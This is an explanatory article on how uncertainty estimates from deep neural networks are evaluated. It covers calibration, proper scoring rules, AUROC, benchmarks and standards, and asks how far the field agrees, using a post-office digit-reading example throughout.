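# Is there a consensus on how to evaluate uncertainty in deep learning, and how far should a young field's results be trusted?

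## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it is tested

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning studies ways for a neural network to estimate how likely each of its predictions is to be wrong. Deep learning fits networks with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, to large collections of examples. These networks classify images, transcribe speech and answer questions. They are often accurate, but they can also assign high confidence to wrong answers.

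An uncertainty estimate is any number, set or distribution that a model gives to show how uncertain its prediction is. It matters most when someone can act on it. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives medical image analysis and vehicle control as examples of fields where users need to be able to ignore an uncertain prediction or pass it to an expert.

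### From an image to a decision

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, mention a post office that sorts letters by postcode, and the example is simple enough to follow all the way through. A machine photographs a handwritten digit, and a classifier has to name it. The network turns the pixels into ten scores, one per digit, which practitioners call logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "7" gets a score of 4, "1" gets 3, "9" gets 1, and the other digits get scores too low to matter. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

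pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the score of class k. The result is 0.705 for a 7, 0.260 for a 1 and 0.035 for a 9. This list of probabilities over all possible answers is the predictive distribution, and its largest entry, 0.705, is the network's confidence.

Suppose misrouting a letter costs the office ten times as much as having a clerk check it. The machine gives a probability of 0.295 that the digit is not a 7, so sorting the letter as a 7 has an expected cost of 0.295 × 10, or 2.95 times the cost of a check. The letter should therefore go to the clerk. At these costs, the machine should sort a letter without a clerk only when its confidence is above 0.9. If its confidence in the same 7 had been 0.95, it would have sorted the letter itself, so the decision depends on the confidence as well as the digit. The machine could also decline to answer and set the letter aside to be photographed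 again.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin flip, for which even the best model can give only probabilities. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may also consider the two answers equally likely, but can find the right one in a dictionary. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

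The terms grew out of an older distinction between probability as long-run frequency and probability as degree of belief. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces their entry into machine learning to work published between 2014 and 2017. The distinction between them is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so a new feature can remove uncertainty that more examples could not. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) accordingly treats the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

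### How a network produces the estimate

Gillis and Trappenberg's timeline lists more than thirty methods. Most are variations on a few ideas.

Plain softmax confidence requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They also found that wrong answers tend to receive lower confidence than right ones, so confidence can be useful for ranking answers even when it is a poor estimate of the probability that they are correct.

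Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's probabilities by dividing every logit by one number T, the temperature. The developer picks the T that gives the best log loss (defined below) on data held back from training. In the post office example, T = 2 would lower the confidence in the 7 from 0.705 to 0.547 and leave 7 as the answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

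A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights that ordinary training produces with a probability distribution over weights. It starts from a prior distribution, updates it on the training data D to get a posterior, and averages the predictions of all weight settings w in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For all but the simplest networks this calculation is out of reach, so practical versions approximate it.

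Monte Carlo dropout is one such approximation. Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. Gal and Ghahramani keep dropout on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, average the answers and use their spread as the uncertainty estimate.

Deep ensembles are a more direct approach. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks separately, five by default, from different random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities. With five networks, training and prediction each take five times as much computation as with one.

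Methods that give several predictions for one input can also be used to split uncertainty into its two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. The split usually uses entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. The entropy of the averaged prediction counts as total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions as aleatoric, and the difference as epistemic. If two networks both give fifty-fifty between 7 and 1, the difference is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one network gives all its probability to 7 and the other gives all of it to 1, the average is still fifty-fifty, but each prediction has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

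Evidential networks are designed to make the same split in a single pass. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) describes a network that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give each class an average probability of 50%, but under (1, 1) every probability is equally plausible, while under (100, 100) the distribution is concentrated tightly around 50%.

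Conformal prediction works on top of any of these models and gives a set of answers. The developer records the probability the network gave to the correct label for each image in a labelled calibration set, then finds the threshold that about 90% of those probabilities reach, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set. The set of answers for a new image includes every label whose probability reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 0.2, the letter above would get the set {7, 1}. The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new images and the calibration images are statistically interchangeable.

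### The standard tests

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of 100 answers given 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin m, and weights it by the bin's share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

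Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 letters, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.92, and a second bin holds the other 400, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058. ECE is lower when average confidence is closer to accuracy within each bin.

Log loss looks at one prediction at a time, and the tester averages over the test set:

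log loss = −log p(what happened)

Log loss scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and the score grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the post office prediction scores 0.35 if the digit was a 7, 1.35 if it was a 1 and 3.35 if it was a 9.

The Brier score uses squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, with yₖ equal to 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others:

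Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

The same prediction has a Brier score of 0.16 if the true class is 7 and 1.05 if it is 1. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors by the number of classes, which would turn 0.16 into 0.016. Brier scores from two papers may therefore be on different scales. The score is lower when the probabilities are closer to the outcome and, unlike log loss, it limits the penalty for a single mistake.

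Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If a yes-or-no event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², counting the squared error once rather than for both outcomes. This simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so stating the true probability minimizes the expected score. The second term doesn't depend on p, so even a perfect forecaster of an uncertain event has a score above zero.

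When the target is a number, such as the weight of a parcel, a model can give an interval from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. Two figures then go together:

coverage = share of test cases with l ≤ y ≤ u

width = average of (u − l)

Intervals are judged by their coverage, meaning whether they contain the true value as often as stated, and by whether they are narrow enough to use. Neither measure means much alone, because an interval from zero to a tonne covers the weight of every parcel but is too wide to be useful. For sets of labels, the number of labels replaces width. In *probly*, a paper on a software package of that name, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared conformal methods on an image collection called MiceBone. Two methods had almost identical coverage, 90.0% and 89.9%, but one averaged 1.46 labels per set and the other 1.82. These figures are averages over all inputs.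 Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and average coverage does not guarantee that.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, deals only with order. Where u is the uncertainty score and the task is to find mistakes,

AUROC = P(u of a random wrong answer > u of a random right answer)

AUROC measures how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. If two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.2 and three right answers have 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the wrong answer has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A score that carries no information gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every uncertainty score would leave it unchanged. With plain softmax confidence, Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 97% on handwritten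 digits and 87% on the harder collection of photographs in 100 classes.

Selective prediction brings the test closer to use by letting the model decline. The tester removes the most uncertain share r of the inputs and computes

accuracy at r = right answers among the inputs kept / number of inputs kept

Hofman and colleagues repeat this for values of r from zero up towards one and report the area under the resulting curve. The test rewards an estimate that puts the mistakes among the declined cases, but a model that makes few mistakes to begin with also scores well. (Papers on selective prediction often use "coverage" for the share of inputs that the model answers, which has nothing to do with the coverage of intervals.)

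Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection asks whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data, such as a bird shown to a network that has only seen cats and dogs. The standard score is again an AUROC, with foreign inputs in place of wrong answers:

AUROC = P(u of a random foreign input > u of a random familiar input)

An out-of-distribution detection test rewards higher uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data, and the result depends heavily on which inputs the tester picks. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, softmax confidence separated a ten-class photograph collection from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The same method had an AUROC of only 61% when a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text had to separate that text from weblogs, which are similar in style.

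Hofman and colleagues add active learning, in which uncertainty estimates are used to choose which unlabelled examples people label next. The faster the model improves from training on those examples, the better the estimates score.

Most of these methods and tests have been in use for little more than a decade. Monte Carlo dropout and ECE in its present form date from 2015, deep ensembles and the softmax baseline from 2016, temperature scaling from 2017, and evidential networks from 2018. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection". Some of the work is older. The Brier score dates from 1950, by 1970 statisticians were analysing classifiers with an option to refuse, and Bayesian neural networks go back to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995.

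### Why evaluation is a problem of its own

To measure accuracy, a tester compares each prediction with a label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues say that uncertainty is hard to evaluate because no test image comes with the probability that a model should have given. If the digit on the envelope turns out to be a 7, that outcome is consistent with a stated probability of either 0.705 or 0.95.

Counting correct answers over many cases helps only in part. Suppose a network reads 100 letters, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. Each letter may have had an 80% chance of being read correctly. Or 80 may have been plain and 20 in a handwriting style that the network always misreads, in which case 0.8 was wrong for every letter. The count can't distinguish these possibilities. Datasets in which many people label the same image come closer to supplying the true probability, but with an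 ordinary test set the tester has to measure something observable instead: the success rate among answers with similar confidence, the probability given to the actual outcome, or whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. These measures can rank models differently.

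## What consensus would mean, and how much of it exists

Different measures can rank models differently, so testers have to choose between them. A consensus on evaluation could mean any of five kinds of agreement.

Researchers could agree on what an uncertainty estimate is for, such as deciding which letters go to the clerk, and on terms, so that "epistemic uncertainty" means the same in every paper. They could agree on scores, for instance that digit readers should be compared by log loss. They could also agree on an evaluation protocol, which specifies the task, data, scores, baselines (simple methods that a new one has to beat), tuning and number of repeated runs. Finally, they could agree on which methods perform best. They can agree on some of these and not others. Two groups may both report log loss and still disagree about the best method, because one tested on clean scans of envelopes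 and the other on smudged ones.

### When agreement is evidence

Sociologists can measure whether researchers agree without judging who is right. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman did this in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), using records of which papers cite which. When scientists contest a question, their papers tend to form clusters whose members mostly cite each other. Modularity measures this division as the share of citations that stay inside a cluster minus the share expected by chance. With two clusters of equal size, chance alone would keep half the citations inside, so modularity is 0.4 if 90% stay inside and 0.05 if 55% do. Shwed and Bearman found that modularity fell as consensus formed in cases that scientists now treat as settled, such as the finding that smoking causes cancer.

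Camps can also come to agree because they share a mistake or a habit. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller sets out conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement. The parties must mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions. Their agreement must appear to rest on several separate lines of evidence. They must also be socially diverse, which makes a common interest or bias a less likely explanation. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers expects a claim to last if at least 95% of the relevant experts would call it an established fact and if they belong to a large, diverse community.

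These tests apply to claims that can be true or false, such as the claim that deep ensembles give better estimates than Monte Carlo dropout on distorted images. They don't apply to the choice of a name or a purpose. Agreeing on one meaning for "epistemic uncertainty" makes papers easier to read but isn't a discovery, and the choice of purpose depends on what users need. Scores are a mixed case. It is a theorem that log loss rewards true probabilities, but whether log loss suits a post office depends on what the post office needs.

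Miller's condition about shared meanings also links the five levels. If two groups use the same word for different quantities, their agreement on which method is best is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Purposes

Documents written for different readers list overlapping uses for uncertainty estimates. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a specification on uncertainty quantification from the German standards institute, covers six: monitoring a system while it runs, transfer learning (reusing a model for a new task), out-of-distribution detection, active learning, reinforcement learning and combining several data sources. Hofman and colleagues call selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning the standard tasks.

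Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), at the software company Dataiku, offer a third list in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*. They argue that evaluation is inconsistent because researchers never made clear what they want from an uncertainty estimate, and they propose five tasks. Retention hands the most uncertain cases to a human expert, and error detection flags likely mistakes. Out-of-distribution detection flags single unfamiliar inputs, while shift detection checks whether a whole batch of data has changed. Performance drop prediction estimates how much worse a model does on new, unlabelled data.

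Out-of-distribution detection appears on all three lists, and two include some form of declining or handing over doubtful cases. The lists differ in which uses they include, but no one in these documents argues that another's use is illegitimate. A single estimate may not serve every use. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that each standard technique has its own strengths and weaknesses, so a developer needs one whose properties match the use case.

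For example, if the post office clerk has time to check 5% of the letters each day, the machine only has to rank the riskiest letters first. If the machine has to sort a letter without the clerk whenever its probability is above 0.9, its probabilities must also be calibrated.

### Terms

Nearly all of these authors use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but Bouvier and colleagues say that uncertainty itself has no agreed formal definition. In *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024) start by defining it as "lack of knowledge", which they concede is broad and perhaps vague. They add that the overlapping meanings of reliability, confidence, uncertainty and probability make the subject hard to investigate.

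Some differences are easy to miss because the surveys use the same terms. Gawlikowski and colleagues use "data uncertainty" to mean aleatoric uncertainty, and they count poor coverage by the training data as model uncertainty. Fakour and colleagues count it as a source of data uncertainty, and note that other authors do the opposite. If the post office trained its machine on almost no letters from one region, the machine's uncertainty about that region's handwriting would be model uncertainty in the first survey and data uncertainty in the second, although both would call it epistemic.

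Even "low uncertainty" can mean two things. Fakour and colleagues describe an ensemble of ten networks that all give the same digit a probability of 0.3. They conclude that the ensemble's uncertainty is low because its members agree. Under the entropy split described earlier, ten identical predictions have zero epistemic uncertainty, but their total uncertainty is high because 70% of the probability lies on other digits. A clerk told only that the machine had "low uncertainty" might let the letter through.

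Gillis and Trappenberg also use "gold standard" in two senses. They apply it to deep ensembles for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and to long sampling runs for closely approximating a Bayesian posterior. They give the sampling methods only medium ratings, so approximating the posterior closely is evidently a different goal from doing well on the usual tests.

### Scores

Fakour and colleagues know of no universally accepted metric for uncertainty quantification, though they say some are widely used. They use "metric" both for measures of how uncertain a prediction is, such as entropy, and for scores of whether that uncertainty was accurate. To score accuracy, they firmly recommend a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. In chemistry, Maria Rasmussen and colleagues reported in *Uncertain of Uncertainties?* (2023) that there was no consensus yet on how to evaluate uncertainty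 estimates and that studies generally used different metrics.

Surveys nonetheless cover much the same scores, including ECE, log loss, the Brier score and AUROC, and a reader who knows these four can follow most of the literature. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several scores together, because a method can be well calibrated and still uninformative. That advice leaves open which score should take priority when they conflict.

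A familiar name can also refer to several different measures. Gawlikowski and colleagues list four binned measures of calibration error. These differ in whether they include only the top answer or every class, and in whether the bins have equal widths or equal numbers of predictions.

Researchers also score selective prediction in different ways. Suppose a machine reads 100 letters and gets 20 wrong, and 15 of those mistakes are among its 20 least certain readings. Hofman and colleagues would drop those 20 letters and compute accuracy on the rest, which is 75 out of 80, or 93.75%. Bouvier and colleagues would instead score all 100 after an expert supplies the right answers for those 20. They use the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, but plain accuracy would be 95 out of 100.

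If the machine hands over a share r of the letters, the second figure is r + (1 − r) × the first, so the two figures rank methods in the same order at any single value of r. But both groups average over all values of r, and the second average gives less weight to cases where the machine hands over a large share. The two averages could therefore rank two methods differently, even though both groups claim to test the same ability.

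### Protocols

In a 2021 survey, Gawlikowski and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear standardized protocol for testing uncertainty methods. They also found the choice of datasets "mostly consistent" across the papers they reviewed. Both statements can be true because the papers use the same few image collections but differ in their experimental details.

Bouvier and colleagues document the variation in a table of eight works published between 2017 and 2021. Five of the eight test calibration, four test retention and three test out-of-distribution detection. The data range from handwritten digits and eye scans to weather records and machine translation. No two works use the same combination of datasets and tasks. The sample is small and the table doesn't include the selection criteria, but several of the works are among the field's best-known comparisons.

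Hofman and colleagues were still making this complaint in 2026. They wrote that there was no standardized evaluation protocol, and that methods with the same goal were evaluated with different tasks, datasets and metrics. Yet their benchmark describes a "standard protocol" for selective prediction and another for out-of-distribution detection, and it takes the datasets for the latter from earlier published work. So there are conventions within a single task that a newcomer can look up, but researchers have not agreed on which tasks a method must be tested on, with which data and against which baselines.

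Shared test suites are meant to provide a common protocol. Gillis and Trappenberg point to OpenOOD, for out-of-distribution detection, and Uncertainty Baselines, a collection of reference methods and tests. Both combine protocols, datasets and working code so that others can repeat a comparison. But this creates a common protocol only if most people use the same suite. The paper that introduced Uncertainty Baselines is one of the eight rows in Bouvier and colleagues' table, with its own combination of data and tasks.

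The choice of baselines also varies with the type of method being tested. Gawlikowski and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were by far the most common baselines, and that plain softmax confidence was almost always included. Beyond these, researchers tended to compare their method with close relatives. Those working on Bayesian networks mostly chose other approximations to the Bayesian calculation, while those working on single-pass methods favoured distance-based methods when testing out-of-distribution detection. This pattern, similar to the one Shwed and Bearman looked for in citations, suggests that the field still has camps.

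### What the standards settle

A formal standard could impose a protocol where custom has not. The German specification, DIN SPEC 92005, is the furthest along. DIN published the free 46-page document in March 2024. A consortium wrote it and the organisations named in its foreword approved it, so it records an agreement among those organisations, which is narrower than agreement across the field. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that provided the deputy chairman, says the document offers consolidated terminology, a classification of the sources of uncertainty and a set of requirements.

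The specification is much less definite about evaluation. Its requirements and recommendations have headings for statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, and for whether people can understand the results. But the calibration metrics are in an annex that DIN labels "informative" and whose title describes them as "exemplary". An informative annex imposes no requirements, so the choice of calibration metric appears to be left to the developer. No clause has a heading for test datasets, baselines or the comparison of methods.

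The specification also sets no requirements for the uncertainty criteria that safety functions need, which is where a threshold would matter most. DIN's example of such a function is detecting people in a hazardous area. A company building such a detector can use the document's vocabulary but won't find in it how reliable the uncertainty estimates have to be.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a counterpart, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024), numbered TS 25223. They registered the project on 6 August 2024. In June 2026, the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute still listed it at stage 20.00, which means that a committee has added a new project to its work programme. National catalogues can lag behind, but this one contained no sign of a finished text.

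In its project proposal, IEC describes uncertainty quantification as established but still growing very fast, and says that it lacks standardization work reflecting the state of the art. IEC also mentions a need for "objectively verifiable criteria". The planned clauses nevertheless follow the German document closely, covering terminology, applications, approaches, and then guidance and requirements, with informative annexes. If the committee keeps to that plan, the international text will probably do more to unify vocabulary than to settle how researchers compare methods.

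### Which methods win

Gillis and Trappenberg make the strongest claim of agreement at this level, describing deep ensembles as the gold standard in their overview of the field. Their comparison table rates methods as high, medium or low on calibration and out-of-distribution detection, where "high" means comparable to deep ensembles and "low" means near or below plain softmax confidence.

Ensembles therefore get the top rating by definition, and the scale has no grade for a method that beats them. The credal deep ensemble, which outputs ranges of probabilities, improved on ordinary deep ensembles in the work that proposed it. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate it slightly above medium and note that few independent tests exist. For five of the table's nineteen entries, direct tests were limited, so they inferred the rating from how the method works. They call the ratings indicative and warn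 that the underlying studies used different networks, datasets and kinds of shift.

Bouvier and colleagues came to a less favourable view of uncertainty methods in general. They trained several kinds of binary classifier on seven tabular datasets, such as personal data for predicting income. On each of five tasks, they compared uncertainty methods, including conformal prediction and an ensemble of ten networks, with a simpler baseline. For tasks about the model's mistakes, the baseline was the model's highest probability, and for tasks about unfamiliar data, it was an input's average distance to its ten nearest training examples with the same label. They averaged the results over ten random seeds and the seven datasets.

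Bouvier and colleagues concluded that no uncertainty method clearly outperformed the others, and they recommended the simple baselines for detecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs. For a single neural network, plain confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.789 for recalibrated probabilities and 0.718 for the best conformal score. For the ensemble, total uncertainty and plain confidence both reached 0.798. In out-of-distribution detection, the distance baseline scored 0.639, while the best uncertainty score, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, scored 0.579.

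Part of this result follows from the set-up. With two classes, the entropy of a prediction falls steadily as the larger probability rises, so total uncertainty and plain confidence rank the inputs identically and must tie on any ranking test. The ensemble's baseline was also its own confidence, so the tie doesn't show whether ten networks are better than one. The choice of unfamiliar inputs was also unusual. In the income data, the familiar cases were men and the unfamiliar ones were women, with the column for sex removed, so an uncertainty estimate could reasonably be low for many of the women's records.

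The result for distance is harder to dismiss, because a method that ignored the classifier did better than every score derived from one. But it comes from seven tabular datasets and gives little guidance on image networks, where most of the evidence for ensembles comes from. Even on images, the ranking of methods depends on the task. Hofman and colleagues found that a plain single network was highly competitive at selective prediction but clearly behind deep ensembles at detecting distant foreign inputs.

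### A verdict on each level

Researchers and standards writers largely agree on what uncertainty estimates are for. They do not need to agree on which use matters most, since a post office and a hospital can reasonably want different things.

Researchers share a vocabulary for uncertainty, but surveys define the terms differently, so a reader has to check each paper's definitions before comparing its results with another's. Standards could help soonest with these definitions.

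The field shares a set of scores and a mathematical result about which of them reward true probabilities. It has no agreed rule for choosing among the scores or for deciding what to do when they conflict. There is no general consensus on protocols, and the researchers best placed to know have said so from 2021 to 2026. Conventions within single tasks are progress, but they don't yet make results comparable across the field.

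On methods, many researchers agree that a new proposal should be compared with deep ensembles. This is good evidence of how they regard ensembles, but weaker evidence that ensembles are best. By Miller's standard, the agreement should rest on separate lines of evidence, but many of the studies behind it use the same few image datasets, and Gillis and Trappenberg repeatedly rely on one set of shift tests that Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues published in 2019. These surveys also don't report a poll of experts that could be compared with Vickers's 95%. The agreement justifies including a deep ensemble in a comparison on a new problem, but not assuming that it will perform best.

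## Why standard scores rank the same models differently

In this invented example, three models each read the same ten letters and get eight right. Each model gives every reading a confidence. The scores below treat each reading as simply right or wrong, and the confidence as the probability that it is right. Model A gives all ten readings a confidence of 0.80. Model B gives 0.99 to its eight right readings and 0.60 to both wrong ones. Model C also gives 0.99 to its right readings, but 0.9999 to one wrong reading and 0.50 to the other.

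| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.191 | 1 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.9999, 0.50 | 0.142 | 0.125 | 0.998 | 0.5 |

Models A, B and C are equally accurate, but from best to worst, ECE ranks them A, B, C, the Brier score ranks them B, C, A, and log loss ranks them B, A, C. AUROC puts B first and ties A and C. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other scores. The Brier score here counts each squared error once, and AUROC counts a tie as half.

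A has an ECE of zero because its confidence matches its accuracy. But it gives every letter the same confidence, so the clerk can't use it to find the two wrong readings. B separates the wrong readings from the right ones perfectly. Its ECE is high because it gave 0.60 to two readings that were both wrong, which accounts for 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 of its 0.128.

The Brier score puts A last because it also counts how well a model separates easy cases from hard ones. The two terms of the expected score given earlier can be averaged over a test set by grouping readings with the same confidence p, with q as the share of right answers in each group. The average of (p − q)² is the calibration error, and the average of q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains within the groups. If the ten letters were the whole population, A would have no calibration error and a remainder of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. B would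 have no remainder, because each of its groups is entirely right or entirely wrong, and all of its 0.072 would be calibration error. ECE leaves out the remainder, which would make up all of A's Brier score.

A and C swap places between the Brier score and log loss because of a single letter. C's wrong reading at 0.9999 adds −log 0.0001 = 9.21 to a ten-letter total of 9.98. Under the Brier score, a letter can add at most 1. If C had given that reading 0.98 instead, its log loss would fall from 0.998 to 0.469, which is better than A's. Its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1, because the wrong reading would now have a lower confidence than all the right ones. Its Brier score and ECE would hardly change, going from 0.125 to 0.121 and from 0.142 to 0.140.

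### Measuring calibration error

Ten letters are also too few to judge calibration. If readings given 0.60 are right 60% of the time, two such readings will both be wrong 16% of the time, so B may be better calibrated than its ECE suggests. The same problem affects real test sets, because ECE depends on the accuracy within each bin, and a bin may hold only a few dozen cases.

A perfectly calibrated model that gives 50 readings a confidence of 0.8 gets 40 right on average, but in any one test it may get 37 or 44. The standard deviation of the observed accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, and the average distance from 0.8 is about 0.045. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so a shortfall in one bin doesn't cancel an excess in another. If all the bins are like this one, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.045. With 25 readings per bin the figure rises to 0.064, and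 with 5,000 it falls to 0.0045. Two models whose ECEs differ by 0.02 on a small test set may therefore be equally well calibrated.

Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model gives 50 readings a confidence of 0.82 and gets them all right, then gives another 50 a confidence of 0.88 and gets 35 right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85. With ten bins, all 100 readings fall between 0.8 and 0.9, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.18. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats sampling noise and cancellation within bins as separate errors that an estimate must account for.

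The position of the bins matters as well as their number. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) notes that bins of equal width may contain almost no cases, which makes the accuracy within them hard to estimate. Nixon and colleagues proposed adaptive bins in 2019. That year, Kumar and colleagues gave an example of a miscalibrated model with a binned error of exactly zero, and proposed a correction for bias in the binned estimate.

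No choice of bins solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a theorem about any formula that estimates the squared version of calibration error from test data. If a model's confidences can take every value in some range around c, then for some data distributions the formula's average estimate will be wrong by c(1 − c)/2 or an amount arbitrarily close to that. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, however large the test set is.

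Hardly any two test cases have exactly the same confidence, so a model's accuracy at an exact confidence usually can't be measured directly. A model could be always right at some exact confidences near 0.8 and always wrong at others, mixed so finely that 80% of its predictions in any small range there are right. Its test results would look like those of a calibrated model. Real networks probably don't behave like this, so it is reasonable to estimate calibration by assuming that accuracy changes gradually with confidence.

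Chatterjee and Barber use that assumption to avoid bins. They sort the test cases by confidence, subtract each case's confidence from its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), multiply the differences of neighbouring cases and average the products. If a calibrated model's confidence is near 0.8, the difference is about +0.2 four times in five and −0.8 one time in five. Both the difference and the product of two independent differences then average zero. If the true accuracy were 0.7, each difference would average −0.1 and the product would average 0.01, the square of the gap between accuracy and confidence. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

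*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model would gain from recalibration. The method fits a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the test data, applies it to the rest and takes the improvement in a suitably chosen score as the calibration error. A fitted correction can't beat the best possible one, so on average this estimate also can't exceed the true calibration error. On test problems with a known calibration error, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more classes.

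Binned ECE, by contrast, tends to be too high, according to Berta and colleagues. A reader comparing values from two papers therefore needs to know which estimator each one used and the number of bins. A low value from either of the newer methods is weaker evidence of good calibration than a high value is of bad calibration.

### The decisions behind a proper score

A better estimator would still rank A first, because A is well calibrated. Log loss and the Brier score, both proper scoring rules, avoid this problem. But they can rank models differently when every model is wrong, even with unlimited test data.

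Suppose a certain kind of letter has a 10% chance of being misread. One model puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 30%. The first model's expected Brier score is (0.001 − 0.1)² = 0.010 above the best possible value, and the second's is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.040 above it. For log loss, the excesses are 0.37 and 0.12. The first model therefore does better on the Brier score, even though it underestimates the chance of a misreading by a factor of 100. The second, which overestimates it by a factor of 3, does better on log loss.

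An old result in statistics explains this disagreement by showing that these scores are averages of the costs of decisions. The post office has to decide whether to send each letter to the clerk. It can make two mistakes, checking a correct reading (a needless check) or failing to check a wrong one (a miss). If we scale the costs so that they add up to 1, a needless check costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. In the earlier example, a misrouted letter cost ten times as much as a check. Checking a wrong reading would have cost 1 instead of 10, so a miss costs an extra 9, and c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If f is the machine's stated probability that the reading is wrong, the rule with the lowest expected cost is to check the letter whenever f is above c. With c = 0.1, this is the earlier rule of sorting without a clerk only above a confidence of 0.9.

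The cost of one letter is then:

cost = 1 − c if the reading is wrong and f ≤ c

cost = c if the reading is right and f > c

cost = 0 otherwise

A researcher who doesn't know c can average over all its possible values, giving each a weight w(c). The average cost is:

for a wrong reading, ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, with c running from f to 1

for a right reading, ∫ c w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to f

With w(c) = 2 everywhere, the integrals are (1 − f)² and f², which is the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −log f and −log(1 − f), which is log loss. If all the weight is at c = 0.5, the result is the share of wrong answers. The Brier score therefore weights all values of c equally, log loss gives very high weight to values near 0 and 1, where one mistake is far worse than the other, and accuracy depends only on c = 0.5, where both are equally bad.

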